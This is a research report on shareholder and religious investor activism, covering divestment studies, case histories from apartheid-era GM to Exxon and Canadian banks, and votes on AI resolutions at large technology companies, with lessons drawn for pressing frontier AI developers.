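The study is fairly damning about the funds' advertising, but it is a weak test of investor pressure. Ethical funds owned an average of 0.27% of each company. If they all grew by 23%, they would own 0.33%, and a board would be unlikely to notice the difference. The extra money didn't produce more social or environmental resolutions either, so most of the companies probably never felt any pressure. The study doesn't contradict the earlier finding that companies emitted less when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of them.

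Avoiding bad companies may make their behavior worse. Hartzmark and Shue sorted more than 3,000 large companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest group averaged 261 times the emissions of the cleanest. When capital became more expensive, the dirtiest companies polluted more and the cleanest hardly changed. Their explanation is that cleaner production costs money up front and pays off later, so a company that needs cash quickly will stick with its existing dirty process.

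Very few companies have been through a divestment campaign large enough to study this directly. *Counterproductive sustainable investing* relies on other events that make capital more expensive, such as a slump in the company's industry or a change in investors' appetite for dividends, and assumes that companies would respond to divestment in the same way. That is a big assumption, because divestment, unlike a slump, can come with conditions that investors set for their return.

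In practice, though, sustainable investors seldom reward a dirty company for improving. The paper compares Travelers, an insurer with tiny emissions, and Martin Marietta, which makes building materials. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, the reduction would equal less than 1% of what Martin Marietta emits, yet these investors generally prefer companies like Travelers.

### Three hundred letters

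Heeb and Kölbel avoided the selection problem by choosing companies at random. They worked with an index provider, a firm that compiles lists of shares for funds to track. Its climate indices had a rule that would gradually remove companies without a science-based target, a plan for cutting emissions that meets the standards of an independent body, the Science Based Targets initiative. The provider could write to 300 companies, so Heeb and Kölbel chose 300 at random from 1,227 that had made no commitment. They registered their study plan in advance so that they couldn't search for a favorable result afterward.

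The provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each company's board. The letter explained the rule, mentioned that major asset owners backed the strictest index, and asked the company to commit to a target by the end of 2022. The other 927 companies faced the same rule but got no letter, so the experiment measured the effect of pointing out a threat that already existed.

After a year, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0%) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7%). The letters therefore led to about 16 extra commitments, or one for every 19 letters. This estimate is quite uncertain, as Heeb and Kölbel's 90% confidence interval works out to between 3 and 30 extra commitments.

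The provider's letters had not yet increased the share of companies with a target approved by the initiative. That share was 4.0% among companies that got a letter and 4.5% among those that didn't. A year was probably too short to see an increase, since a company can commit just by sending the initiative a letter and then has two years to produce a target.

Kölbel and Heeb (2024) have since added longer-term results to the abstract of *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, another version of the paper. Within two years, the letters raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points. After four years, they had reduced reported emissions by about 18%, with no detectable effect on the companies' value.

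If that is right, the effect is remarkable, because a letter costs almost nothing. It is also hard to reconcile with the number of commitments. If 18% is the average cut across all 300 companies, then even if the extra 6.4% of companies had stopped emitting, the average would have fallen by only 6.4%. Perhaps the letter also spurred cuts at companies that would have set a target anyway, or at some that never set one. Chance or changes in how companies report emissions could also account for some of the cut.

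Heeb and Kölbel warn against generalizing too far from their first result. The request cost little, went from a chief executive to a chair, and came with a definite penalty. They don't know whether the same approach would work for an expensive reform or with a vaguer threat. They also left out 63 companies on Climate Action 100+'s list because they considered the coalition already good at persuading companies to set targets. Hastreiter's findings suggest they overestimated the coalition's influence.

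### What carries over to AI companies

In most of these studies, investor pressure looks less successful when success is defined more strictly. Nearly 90% of the New York funds' proposals ended up in company bylaws, and toxic releases fell by 15%. Climate Action 100+ may have won some distant targets, but it had no detectable effect on carbon intensity. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single success rate. But an investor that reports success in half its engagements has probably changed much less than half of what concerned it.

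Whether a company's promise led to better outcomes is even harder to judge in AI safety. Naaraayanan and colleagues could detect a 15% change because US plants report how much of each chemical they release every year. No similar data exist for the danger that a frontier model poses. Developers largely decide which tests to run and how to describe the results, and prevented catastrophes don't appear in the data. Investors can check whether an outside evaluator got access to a model before its release, but they can't tell how much that access reduced the risk.

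There are also very few companies to study. Heeb and Kölbel needed more than a thousand to detect a difference of about five percentage points. If letters had the same effect on the seven main AI companies, they would produce about 0.37 of an extra commitment in total. Statistical studies are therefore unlikely ever to settle whether investors can influence frontier developers, and anyone who wants to know will have to look at individual cases and at evidence of why a company acted when it did. One advantage of the small number is that a coalition can get to know all seven companies well and follow up on every promise.

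Founders with most of the votes can reject any director whom other shareholders nominate, so founder-controlled companies don't face the threat that seems to have worked for New York. Microsoft and Amazon are much more like the companies that New York's funds targeted.

The research on close votes hardly applies to AI, since shareholder resolutions on AI have fallen far short of a majority. Their sponsors must hope that a losing vote can still get companies to disclose information, as Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan found with climate risk.

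The findings of Heath and of Hartzmark and Shue support the theorists' doubts about divestment. A fund that sells Alphabet and buys a software company that trains no frontier models is doing roughly what a climate fund does when it picks Travelers over Martin Marietta.

The more useful lessons come from how the New York funds and the index provider made their requests. Both asked for one specific thing, and boards had reason to expect consequences if they ignored it. An investor could, for example, ask Microsoft or Amazon to give a named evaluator three months with its next frontier model before release, and say that it will vote against the chair if the company refuses. A large enough group of investors might win something expensive, as New York's funds did, although an AI company could fall behind its competitors by agreeing, a risk that a polluter doesn't face when it buys better filters.

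The word "next" matters in such a request because Climate Action 100+'s record suggests that companies will promise things for the distant future but not for the near future. A safety framework makes this easy, since the developer usually decides when a model has become dangerous enough for the precautions to apply.

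## Case histories of religious and ethical campaigns

Most of the six campaigns below won something, usually a report, a new policy or a few board seats. They rarely changed what the company sold or how much it sold.

### Apartheid South Africa

In February 1971 John Hines, the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church, asked General Motors (GM) to end its manufacturing in South Africa, where apartheid laws segregated the Black majority and denied it the vote. In his letter, he argued on business as well as moral grounds. The Press' *Call to G.M* (1971) quotes his prediction that apartheid would lead to "great instability and turmoil."

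The church owned 12,574 of GM's 285.5 million shares (about 0.004%), according to Time. Its resolution, the first from a religious organization, lost that May. The Pension Boards of the United Church of Christ put support at around 3%, but the lawyer who drafted the resolution told The Living Church it was 2%. Harvard University owned about 23 times as many shares and voted against the resolution, according to The Harvard Crimson's *GM Proxy*.

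Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who had recently become GM's first Black director, did speak up for the church at the meeting. In 1977 he published the Sullivan Principles, a code for US companies in South Africa. It asked them to desegregate their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work, and train and promote Black employees. GM and 11 other companies signed at once, and well over 100 eventually did. Signing was much cheaper than leaving, and it gave companies something to say to critics who wanted them out. A consulting firm graded the signatories every year, but it relied largely on information they supplied themselves, and AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness.

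Sullivan eventually decided that his principles weren't enough. In 1985 he gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid, and when the deadline passed he called on US companies to leave.

By then they were under much heavier pressure. Universities, churches and state pension funds had sold shares in companies that stayed, and some cities had stopped buying those companies' products. Chase Manhattan and other banks had stopped renewing loans to South African borrowers. In October 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned new US investment in the country. Later that month GM announced that it would sell its South African business, which was losing money. The church got roughly what it had asked for 15 years earlier, but the local managers who bought the business kept the factories running and built GM's designs under license.

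The share sales themselves seem to have cost the companies very little. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share returns around the days when funds announced that they would divest, Congress acted, or companies said they would leave South Africa. Prices barely moved beyond what the wider market's movement would predict, and the South African stock market hardly reacted either.

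This fits the economic models, in which less scrupulous buyers take over the shares. But the study also found little reaction to the laws, which suggests that investors didn't expect leaving South Africa to cost these companies much. The study also can't show whether divestment worked politically. Every university that argued about its shares gave apartheid more publicity, which may have helped Congress override a popular president's veto.

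### Infant formula

In the 1970s, companies promoted infant formula in poor countries with free samples and saleswomen dressed as nurses. Many mothers had only dirty water to mix it with, or diluted it to make it last, and babies fell ill and died.

The Sisters of the Precious Blood, an order of Catholic nuns, owned shares in the US company Bristol-Myers, one of the formula sellers. In 1976 they sued the company, claiming that its reply to their shareholder resolution had misled other shareholders about how it sold formula. They lost in the first court and appealed, and the company settled in 1978. It agreed to send shareholders a report that included the sisters' account and to cut back some of its marketing.

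Nestlé, the biggest seller of infant formula, was Swiss, so US investors couldn't use Rule 14a-8 to put a resolution to its shareholders. In 1977 activists in Minneapolis called a consumer boycott instead, and US churches provided much of its support. Formula was a small part of Nestlé's sales, but people could also stop buying its coffee and chocolate, so the boycott threatened far more revenue than Nestlé stood to lose by changing how it sold formula.

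In May 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a marketing code by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public or give mothers free samples. It binds companies only in countries that have put it into law, which roughly three-quarters have since done at least in part. But it gave the boycotters a written standard and Nestlé a list of things it could do to end the boycott. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984, and the boycott stopped. Campaigners started another in 1988, saying companies were still giving hospitals large amounts of free formula.

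### Gunmakers

Around 2016, ICCR members bought shares in the gunmakers Sturm Ruger and American Outdoor Brands and the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods so they could press the companies on gun safety, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic leaders see growing concern among investors about gun violence*.

In 2018 a Catholic hospital system and the Sisters of the Holy Names of Jesus and Mary took a resolution to a vote at the gunmaker Ruger. They wanted a report by February 2019 on how the company tracked violence involving its guns, what it was doing to make safer ones, and what risks gun violence posed to its finances and reputation. The vote came three months after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Governance Intelligence reported 7.19 million votes in favor and 3.26 million against, or 69% support. Kerber (2018), in *Majority of Sturm Ruger investors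 vote for gun-safety report*, wrote that activists considered it the first win for a proposal of this kind. The nuns and hospitals own too little of Ruger to produce that result, so ordinary fund managers must have supplied most of the votes.

Ruger's chief executive, Christopher Killoy, promised only to write the report. He said in Fortune's *Shareholders Force Gun Company to Prepare Report on the Risks of Selling* (2018) that the resolution could not "force us to change our business." The report came out in 2019, and the filers thought little of it. Insurance Journal's *Gunmaker Shareholders Back Human Rights Impact Reporting Resolution* (2022) describes how, after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, a majority voted for a second resolution, which criticized the report for offering no "meaningful solutions." There is no sign that either vote changed the guns Ruger makes.

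Dick's did stop selling assault-style rifles. It announced the decision within weeks of the Parkland shooting, before the Ruger vote. Its chief executive attributed it to the shooting, not to the investors. Dick's could also afford the change much more easily than Ruger could, because it mostly sells sports equipment and Ruger makes little except guns.

### Opioids

A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Makers and distributors of opioid painkillers had no such protection, and by the end of 2018 one of them, Endo, faced more than 1,500 suits. Even shareholders who didn't care about addiction could lose a lot of money.

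Investors for Opioid and Pharmaceutical Accountability, a coalition that began in 2017, grew to 67 members who managed over $4.2 trillion, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), many of whose own members joined. The coalition made three demands of boards, none of which required a company to sell fewer pills. It wanted them to investigate and report on how they handled the risks of selling opioids, to appoint a chair who was not the chief executive, and to adopt clawback policies, which let a board take back executives' pay after misconduct.

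Other shareholders were receptive. The proposals for board reports won 63% of the vote at Depomed, 61% at Walgreens and 57% at Rite Aid, according to Proxy Preview's *Majority Support For Disclosure Of Opioid Financial Risk*. The resolution at AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, got 41%, but Walgreens owned a large part of that company. According to ICCR's summary of the coalition's first two years, two resolutions at AmerisourceBergen won a majority of the independent votes, and 52% of all the coalition's proposals ended in agreements.

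By the time it disbanded, the coalition could point to many changes. In *Investors for Opioid and Pharmaceutical Accountability*, SHARE, a Canadian nonprofit that helped run the campaign, counts 14 companies that published board risk reports, 17 that adopted clawback policies, and two that set up board committees on opioids. ICCR's *Shareholders told opioid companies they had an oversight problem* reports that the distributors McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

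The gains on pay were limited. Johnson & Johnson recorded more than $5 billion in opioid settlement charges, but its board left them out of the earnings figure it used to set bonuses. SHARE calculated that this raised the chief executive's payouts by more than $2 million in 2019 and 2020. He received nearly $30 million in 2020.

Most of the restrictions on how companies sold opioids came from government lawyers. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three big distributors announced a national settlement worth up to $26 billion. It required the distributors to pool data on their shipments and stop supplying suspicious pharmacies, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to stay out of the opioid business.

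Opioid deaths are a poor measure of whether either effort worked. Opioids killed about 47,600 Americans in 2017 and nearly 80,000 in 2022, but illegally made fentanyl caused most of the increase. Doctors had been writing fewer opioid prescriptions since 2012, five years before the coalition existed.

### ExxonMobil

In 2021, a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1 nominated four people with experience in the energy industry to replace members of Exxon's 12-person board. The fund owned 0.02% of Exxon, according to ESG Investor's *Exxon Exits*. It argued that Exxon was spending badly and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil. The California teachers' pension fund supported it, and so did BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. Three of the four nominees won seats.

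Climate was only part of the reason the campaign succeeded. Exxon's shareholders had earned less than 1% a year between 2007 and 2019, while Chevron's earned about 6%. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* attributes the result partly to a view that the existing directors lacked relevant experience. A religious investor proposing the same nominees would probably have lost if Exxon had been more profitable.

At first the new board seemed to make a difference. Exxon set a 2030 net-zero emissions goal for the shale operations it runs in the Permian Basin, its main US oil region, and promised to invest $15 billion in low-carbon projects over six years. Andrew Logan of Ceres, an investor network, told ESG Investor that the company had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target.

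But the goal covered emissions from producing oil, and most of the damage comes from burning it. In 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, with the support of the three new directors. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) reports that Exxon's Permian output rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the board fight to 1.3 million. In December 2025 the company cut its planned low-carbon spending by a third (Webb, *Exxon to cut low-carbon spending by a third*, 2025). It also expected to meet its 2030 targets for emissions intensity four years early, according to S&P Global's *ExxonMobil to moderate low-carbon investments, conditional on policy support* (2025). A company can meet such targets while pumping many more barrels, because they measure emissions per barrel. Exxon plans to raise output by roughly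 another 10% in 2027, according to Baystreet.ca's *ExxonMobil Unleashes Its Next Wave of Oil Production Growth*.

In January 2024 Exxon also sued two shareholders who kept pressing it, the US investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, to keep their resolution off the ballot. The resolution asked Exxon to cut emissions faster. Arjuna and Follow This withdrew it almost immediately, but Exxon continued the suit. The judge dropped Follow This from the case because it was based in the Netherlands. He dismissed the rest in June, after Arjuna pledged to submit no more climate proposals to Exxon. ESG Dive quotes him as calling the pledge "unconditional and irrevocable".

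Exxon therefore got what it wanted without a ruling that shareholders had done anything wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids* (2024) pointed out that other companies could still file similar suits. A small investor can file a resolution for almost nothing but can't afford to defend a federal lawsuit. Support for climate resolutions at Exxon had already fallen sharply by then. Support for one from Follow This dropped from 28% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. ExxonMobil's published results for its 2026 meeting list no climate resolution.

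### Canadian banks

In 2021 Canada's largest banks joined an international alliance and promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. A new campaign group, Investors for Paris Compliance, set out to hold them and other big Canadian companies to such promises. It asked the banks for detailed plans, with policies and dates, for reaching the targets they had announced.

Its 2023 resolution at TD Bank won 23.5% of the vote, while other investors' climate resolutions won about 25% at Scotiabank and 17% at RBC, according to Canada's National Observer. Support at TD rose to 28.6% the next year for a similar request (Lagerquist, *More TD Bank shareholders demand 'credible' details on climate change plans*). These are good results for small investors.

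Scotiabank and RBC left the alliance in early 2025, after Republican politicians in the US had threatened its members with legal trouble. ESG Today's *Scotiabank, RBC Drop Financed Emissions Goals* reports that both banks later abandoned their 2030 targets for the most polluting industries, and Scotiabank also dropped its 2050 goal. The banks blamed changes in government policy and slower technological progress than they had expected.

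Investors for Paris Compliance closed in 2026. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes its conclusion that investor accountability "only works at the margins." The blog post *Shutting the door* (Collapse2050) quotes another passage from the group's final report, in which banks and investors admit to making decisions they know will damage the climate because if they don't, "their competitors will." People who work at frontier AI companies often make the same argument about releasing models.

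Kyra Bell-Pasht, the group's former research director, was a little more positive in Policy Options (2026). She thinks investor pressure, along with better data and press attention, helped get climate risk onto boards' agendas. But she argues capital won't move fast enough until the government changes what is profitable.

Most of the same banks readily agreed to racial equity audits, which several investors had requested. In these audits, an outside firm checks whether a bank treats customers and staff of different races fairly. SHARE (2025) reports that five of the six biggest banks had committed to one since 2023. Scotiabank was the exception, and that April 37% of its shareholders voted for an audit.

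### What the wins had in common

| Campaign and main demand | Share of votes | Law, lawsuits or boycott | Cost to the core business | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GM: leave South Africa | 2–3% | US sanctions; city purchasing bans | Low by 1986, when the unit was losing money | Sold the business after 15 years |
| Nestlé: stop promoting formula to mothers | No vote | Consumer boycott; international code | Fairly low | Accepted the code; disputes continued |
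| Sturm Ruger: report on gun safety | 69% | Federal law protects gunmakers from most suits | Very low for a report, high for different guns | Published a report; no visible change in products |
| Opioid companies: board oversight and rules on pay | 41–63% for board reports | Thousands of lawsuits | Low | Many new policies; settlements restricted sales |
| Exxon: new directors and a plan for using less oil | Three of four nominees won | No law limiting output | Low for board seats, very high for less oil | Some targets; much more oil |
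| Canadian banks: plans to meet net-zero targets | 17–29% | Disclosure rules without visible penalties | High | Two banks dropped their 2030 targets |
| Canadian banks: racial equity audits | 37% at Scotiabank | None requiring an audit | Low | Five of six banks agreed |

The share of votes a resolution receives is a poor guide to the campaign's result. GM eventually ended the conduct the church objected to, even though almost nobody voted for the church's resolution. At Ruger, 69% support produced only a document.

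How much a request would cost the company is a better guide to whether it will agree. The Canadian banks are the clearest example because the same banks received both requests within a few years. An audit might embarrass a bank, but a credible net-zero plan would probably mean refusing loans to oil companies, which are important customers. Companies in the other cases also agreed to disclosures and governance changes much more readily than to changes in their main product.

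When companies accepted a real restriction on their business, someone other than a shareholder had usually threatened them. Congress threatened GM, consumers threatened Nestlé, and state governments threatened the opioid distributors. The New York pension funds' campaign is a partial exception, since the polluters it targeted apparently spent heavily on cleaner plants because their directors feared losing their seats. Exxon directors did lose their seats, but that made less difference. Perhaps this is because a power plant can install better filters and keep selling electricity, while Exxon would have had to sell less oil.

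Majorities also depended on investors who had no particular moral interest in the campaign. Opioid lawsuits and Exxon's poor returns gave them a financial reason to join. Carbon Tracker, a research group that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, argues that investors have restrained oil companies for financial reasons. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry had more than 50 years of reserves in 2014 but only about 23 by 2023. Investors had become less willing to fund growth and wanted dividends instead. They may have doubted future demand for oil, but they had also just lost a great deal of money on shale. Either way, ethical investors couldn't have produced that change by themselves. AI developers might similarly slow down if their investors stopped believing that new data centers would be profitable, but that would have little to do with safety.

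The wording of a demand mattered too. The Ruger filers set a deadline, so anyone could see whether the company had complied, but they didn't specify what a good report would contain. The opioid coalition asked for particular policies, which are harder to satisfy with vague language. For an AI company, this is roughly the difference between asking for "a report on catastrophic risk" and asking it to publish an outside evaluator's findings before each release.

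### Famous cases and borrowed credit

The seven cases in the table can't establish any of this firmly. People remember campaigns that succeeded or failed spectacularly, and most resolutions do neither. In June 2026, for example, nuns went back to GM with a resolution on Indigenous peoples' rights at a lithium mine. It won 15% of the vote, according to Lead the Charge, at least five times what the Episcopal Church got in 1971, but hardly anyone noticed. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed, and the large statistical studies are a much better source for that.

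Selection is less of a problem for comparisons within a single company. Ruger agreed to write a report but refused to change its guns, and the vote's fame doesn't explain that difference, though it might explain why the vote appears in histories of investor activism. Campaigns that few people have heard of seem to follow the same pattern. Zinner told Norton about a resolution by the Caldwell Dominican Sisters that led Archer-Daniels-Midland, a food company, to ban the fees that some migrant workers pay to get a job. The ban is valuable to the workers and cheap for a company of that size. However, ICCR chose to mention this success, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

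The other objection is that investors take credit for what laws and boycotts did, and in some cases they clearly deserve little. The church's vote at GM can't explain why the company left South Africa in 1986 rather than 1976, but new sanctions and losses there can. Endo's board report on opioids, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), came after talks with investors, but a board facing more than 1,500 lawsuits would have examined its opioid business closely anyway.

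One way to divide the credit is to ask who wanted each change. The governments suing opioid companies mainly wanted money and limits on sales. Investors wanted clawback policies and separate board chairs, so they very likely deserve most of the credit for those, although the lawsuits made boards more willing to listen. The cause is even clearer at Ruger, where management opposed the report, lost the vote and then wrote it. Unfortunately, the changes most clearly due to investors also affected the underlying business least.

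Investors sometimes help to bring about laws. After activist shareholders criticized GM in 1970 for having no Black directors, the company put Sullivan on its board. Most large US companies in South Africa later adopted his voluntary code, and the 1986 sanctions law made a similar code compulsory for US employers there with more than 25 workers. Without the shareholders, Congress might still have passed sanctions, but it would have had no tested set of rules to copy.

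Many climate investors have reached a similar view. *Why investors need a more realistic climate agenda*, by Gosling and Hirt, drew on workshops with more than 60 large asset owners and managers. According to Bell-Pasht's summary, these investors think government policy matters most, and the most they can do for the climate is lobby to improve it. That conclusion is convenient for fund managers, who would rather not fight the companies they own. But Investors for Paris Compliance, which had fought such companies for five years, also ended by asking regulators to take over.

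## Resolutions and votes on AI at listed companies

Shareholders have voted on AI at the biggest technology companies since at least 2019, and values-driven investors have lost every vote described below. They were bound to lose at companies whose founders hold most of the voting power, but subtracting the founders' votes gives a rough idea of how many other shareholders agreed with them. The resolutions rarely mention the severe risks that a safety framework covers.

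### What religious investors say about AI

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter setting out Church teaching, gave Catholic investors a reason to concern themselves with AI. Leo XIV argues that technology is never neutral because it reflects the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it." On this view, shareholders are partly responsible for how AI turns out because they help finance it.

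CBIS's *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility* applies the encyclical to share ownership. CBIS, a Catholic asset manager, cites the pope's statement that AI "needs to be disarmed" and his call for independent oversight. It wants investors to engage with AI companies rather than avoid the industry, and to press them on whether AI endangers children, displaces workers, discriminates or helps to kill people. CBIS doesn't ask for outside testing of frontier models before release, but an investor could cite the pope's words on oversight to demand it.

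ICCR also welcomed the encyclical. Its chief executive, Josh Zinner, praised the pope's treatment of corporate power, inequality, the future of work, surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are largely the AI issues ICCR already worked on.

In November 2026 the US Conference of Catholic Bishops revised its investment guidelines for the first time in five years and added a section on AI. The bishops approved the revision 217 to 0, with one abstention (Christian, *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*, 2026). The previous version had drawn ten votes against and five abstentions (InfoVaticana, *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión*, 2026). The conference uses the guidelines for its own money, but dioceses and religious orders can choose whether to follow them.

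The bishops voted to divest from private prisons but only adopted guidelines on AI (Hertzler-McCain, 2026, *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons, pass guidelines on AI*). Bishop Oscar Cantú spoke of significant anxiety about AI among Catholics and his fellow bishops. According to InfoVaticana, Archbishop Shelton Fabre, who presented the new text, said divestment is sometimes appropriate but called shareholder action "an important strategy." Most of the economic theory would support him. However, the text also encourages shareholders to press companies on abortion, euthanasia and assisted suicide, so shareholders will have to divide their attention between AI and these issues.

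The bishops' guidelines could affect votes beyond the bishops' own. Egan-Jones' *Faith-Based* (2026) describes a Catholic voting policy that the proxy adviser offers investors, which follows the guidelines and generally supports resolutions on corporate social responsibility. If Egan-Jones updates the policy to reflect the guidelines' new section on AI, some Catholic funds may vote differently in 2027 without anyone having to persuade each fund.

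### What Catholic funds own, and who disagrees

Catholic funds already invest heavily in AI companies. One US fund tracks a "Catholic values" version of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, and uses the bishops' guidelines to exclude companies. Pensions & Investments (2026) lists its five largest holdings in July as Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together made up about 16% of the fund. It held 441 companies, so the guidelines had excluded only about one in eight.

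The Vatican's bank launched its own index of 50 large US companies in February 2026. It too consists mainly of big technology companies, according to MoneyWeek's *How should a good Catholic invest?*.

At least six Catholic-branded funds own shares in Palantir, according to *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms* (Pan, 2026). Palantir sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities, and advertises an "AI-powered kill chain." A fund can easily own such a company if its weapons rules cover only hardware. CBIS, for example, excludes manufacturers of nuclear weapons, certain other large weapons, assault weapons and civilian small arms. A rule like that may not exclude a company that sells targeting software.

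Catholic sisters who file resolutions at Palantir have to own its shares, so owning them isn't necessarily hypocritical. But a fund that owns shares and votes with management has neither avoided involvement in the company's business nor put any pressure on it.

Religious investors also disagree about what is wrong with AI. Conservative Christian investors, such as the US fund manager Inspire Investing, have pressed technology companies over discrimination against religious and conservative views. ICCR's members worry more about discrimination against racial minorities and immigrants. Both groups might support a report on "AI bias," but they would want it to find different things. Conservative resolutions on social issues usually get only a percent or two of the vote.

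### What ICCR's members asked for in 2026

ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026) lists 415 resolutions that members had filed by February 20. Of these, 255 concerned corporate governance, and one member filed most of those. ICCR counts 10 under AI, or 2.4% of the total, and 11 under surveillance and data privacy, though the categories overlap.

The AI resolutions include:

- **Alphabet, board oversight.** Make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI development and deployment, including risks to human rights.
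- **Alphabet, misinformation.** Commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its generative AI.
- **Amazon.** Align AI sales and development with the company's stated approach to responsible AI.
- **Meta.** Assess how the company uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize advertising, and how they can opt out.
- **Salesforce.** Report on whether the company's AI products comply with its own human rights commitments.
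- **Walmart.** Report on the principles by which the company will address and measure the effects of AI and automation on its workers.
- **CVS Health.** Give the audit committee responsibility for cybersecurity risks from AI, and make sure its members know enough about the subject.

Another AI resolution, at the credit bureau Equifax, concerned agentic AI and consumers' data. ICCR put some related resolutions in other categories. Shareholders asked Nvidia to explain why it sells to the military, given the thin profits and legal risks. Salesforce received a separate request for an annual summary of its military AI projects. Shareholders also asked several companies how they would meet their climate targets while building data centers that use so much electricity.

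Nearly all of these resolutions ask for a report or a change in the board's duties, and the filers usually argue that the company could lose money if it ignores the problem. The Meta resolution, for instance, warns of regulatory trouble and damage to the advertising business. Religious investors may object on moral grounds to a company harvesting private conversations, but they make the financial argument because they need votes from pension managers.

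The Amazon resolution came closest to asking a frontier developer to change how it builds and sells AI, but it apparently never reached the ballot. ICCR listed it as challenged by the company, and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that none of the seven resolutions Amazon tried to exclude that year went to a vote. In 2025, when the SEC still reviewed such challenges, four of the 12 resolutions Amazon tried to exclude went to a vote.

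### Votes before 2026

Amazon also faced one of the earliest votes on AI. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York, led a resolution on Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product. The resolution asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to governments unless the board concluded, from independent evidence, that it didn't contribute to civil and human rights violations. Another resolution at the same meeting asked only for an independent study of those dangers. Amazon tried to keep both off the ballot, but the SEC didn't allow it.

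The resolution to ban sales while the problem remained unresolved won 2.4% of the vote, and the resolution to study the problem won about 28%, more than ten times as much. The company, the product and the shareholders were the same, so the difference in support must come mostly from what the resolutions asked for.

In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. The sisters had wanted this kind of change, although their resolution covered every government agency and the pause covered only police. The vote probably had little to do with it, since the sisters had lost by a huge margin 13 months earlier. Amazon acted during enormous protests, about two weeks after a Minneapolis policeman murdered George Floyd and two days after IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business. Researchers had found that Rekognition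 made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and some of Amazon's own employees had objected to police sales. The investors may have helped keep attention on the issue, but Amazon would probably have paused sales without them.

Shareholders began voting on resolutions about generative AI a few years later. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation from its AI products, and its resolution won 21% of the vote. In February 2024 Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, that the company report on how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal won 37.5%, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43% a few months later.

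Hollywood's writers and actors had just been on strike, partly over AI. The AFL-CIO was also asking for very little. Companies could easily publish any ethical guidelines they had, and would have trouble explaining why they had none.

Another disclosure request, about how Microsoft obtains data to train its models, won 36% of the shareholder vote in December 2024. It came from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that isn't a religious investor. Microsoft's shareholders voted on more AI resolutions in 2025, including one about censorship by generative AI, but none passed.

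In 2025, the AFL-CIO's index funds asked Amazon for an independent assessment of the human rights risks of its AI. Isaiah Thomas, a union organizer and former Amazon warehouse worker quoted by ICCR, talked about algorithms that set production quotas and robots that might injure people. These are concerns about safe AI, but an AI safety researcher who saw only the resolution's title might expect very different ones.

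### How to take out the founders' votes

Outside support makes results from founder-controlled Alphabet and Meta comparable with those from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Let v be the share of votes in favor, and c the share of all votes that insiders cast. If the insiders all vote no, every yes vote must come from the other shareholders, who cast 1 − c of the total. Outside support is therefore:

v / (1 − c)

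A resolution that wins 12% when insiders cast 52% of the votes has outside support of 0.12/0.48, or 25%.

The table uses Glass Lewis's figures for the founders' voting power at the 2026 meetings, which are 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. For Amazon, it is based on the assumption that Jeff Bezos had about 16% of the votes in 2019 and 9% in 2026. The other companies need no adjustment.

| Company and year | Filer | Request | Official support | Outside support |
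| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 2019 | Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds it safe for human rights | 2.4% | 3% |
| Amazon, 2019 | Other shareholders | Independent study of facial recognition | About 28% | 33% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | 21% | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% | 37.5% |
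| Microsoft, 2024 | NLPC | Report on AI training data | 36% | 36% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | NLPC | Report on AI training data | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta, 2026 | NLPC | Report on AI training data | 10.2% | 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Climate-minded shareholders | Report on data centers and climate targets | 18.4% | 20% |
| Meta, 2026 | Climate-minded shareholders | Report on data centers and climate targets | 6.9% | 18% |
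| Alphabet, 2026 | ICCR members | Report on data centers and climate targets | 7.4% | 16% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | ICCR members | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |

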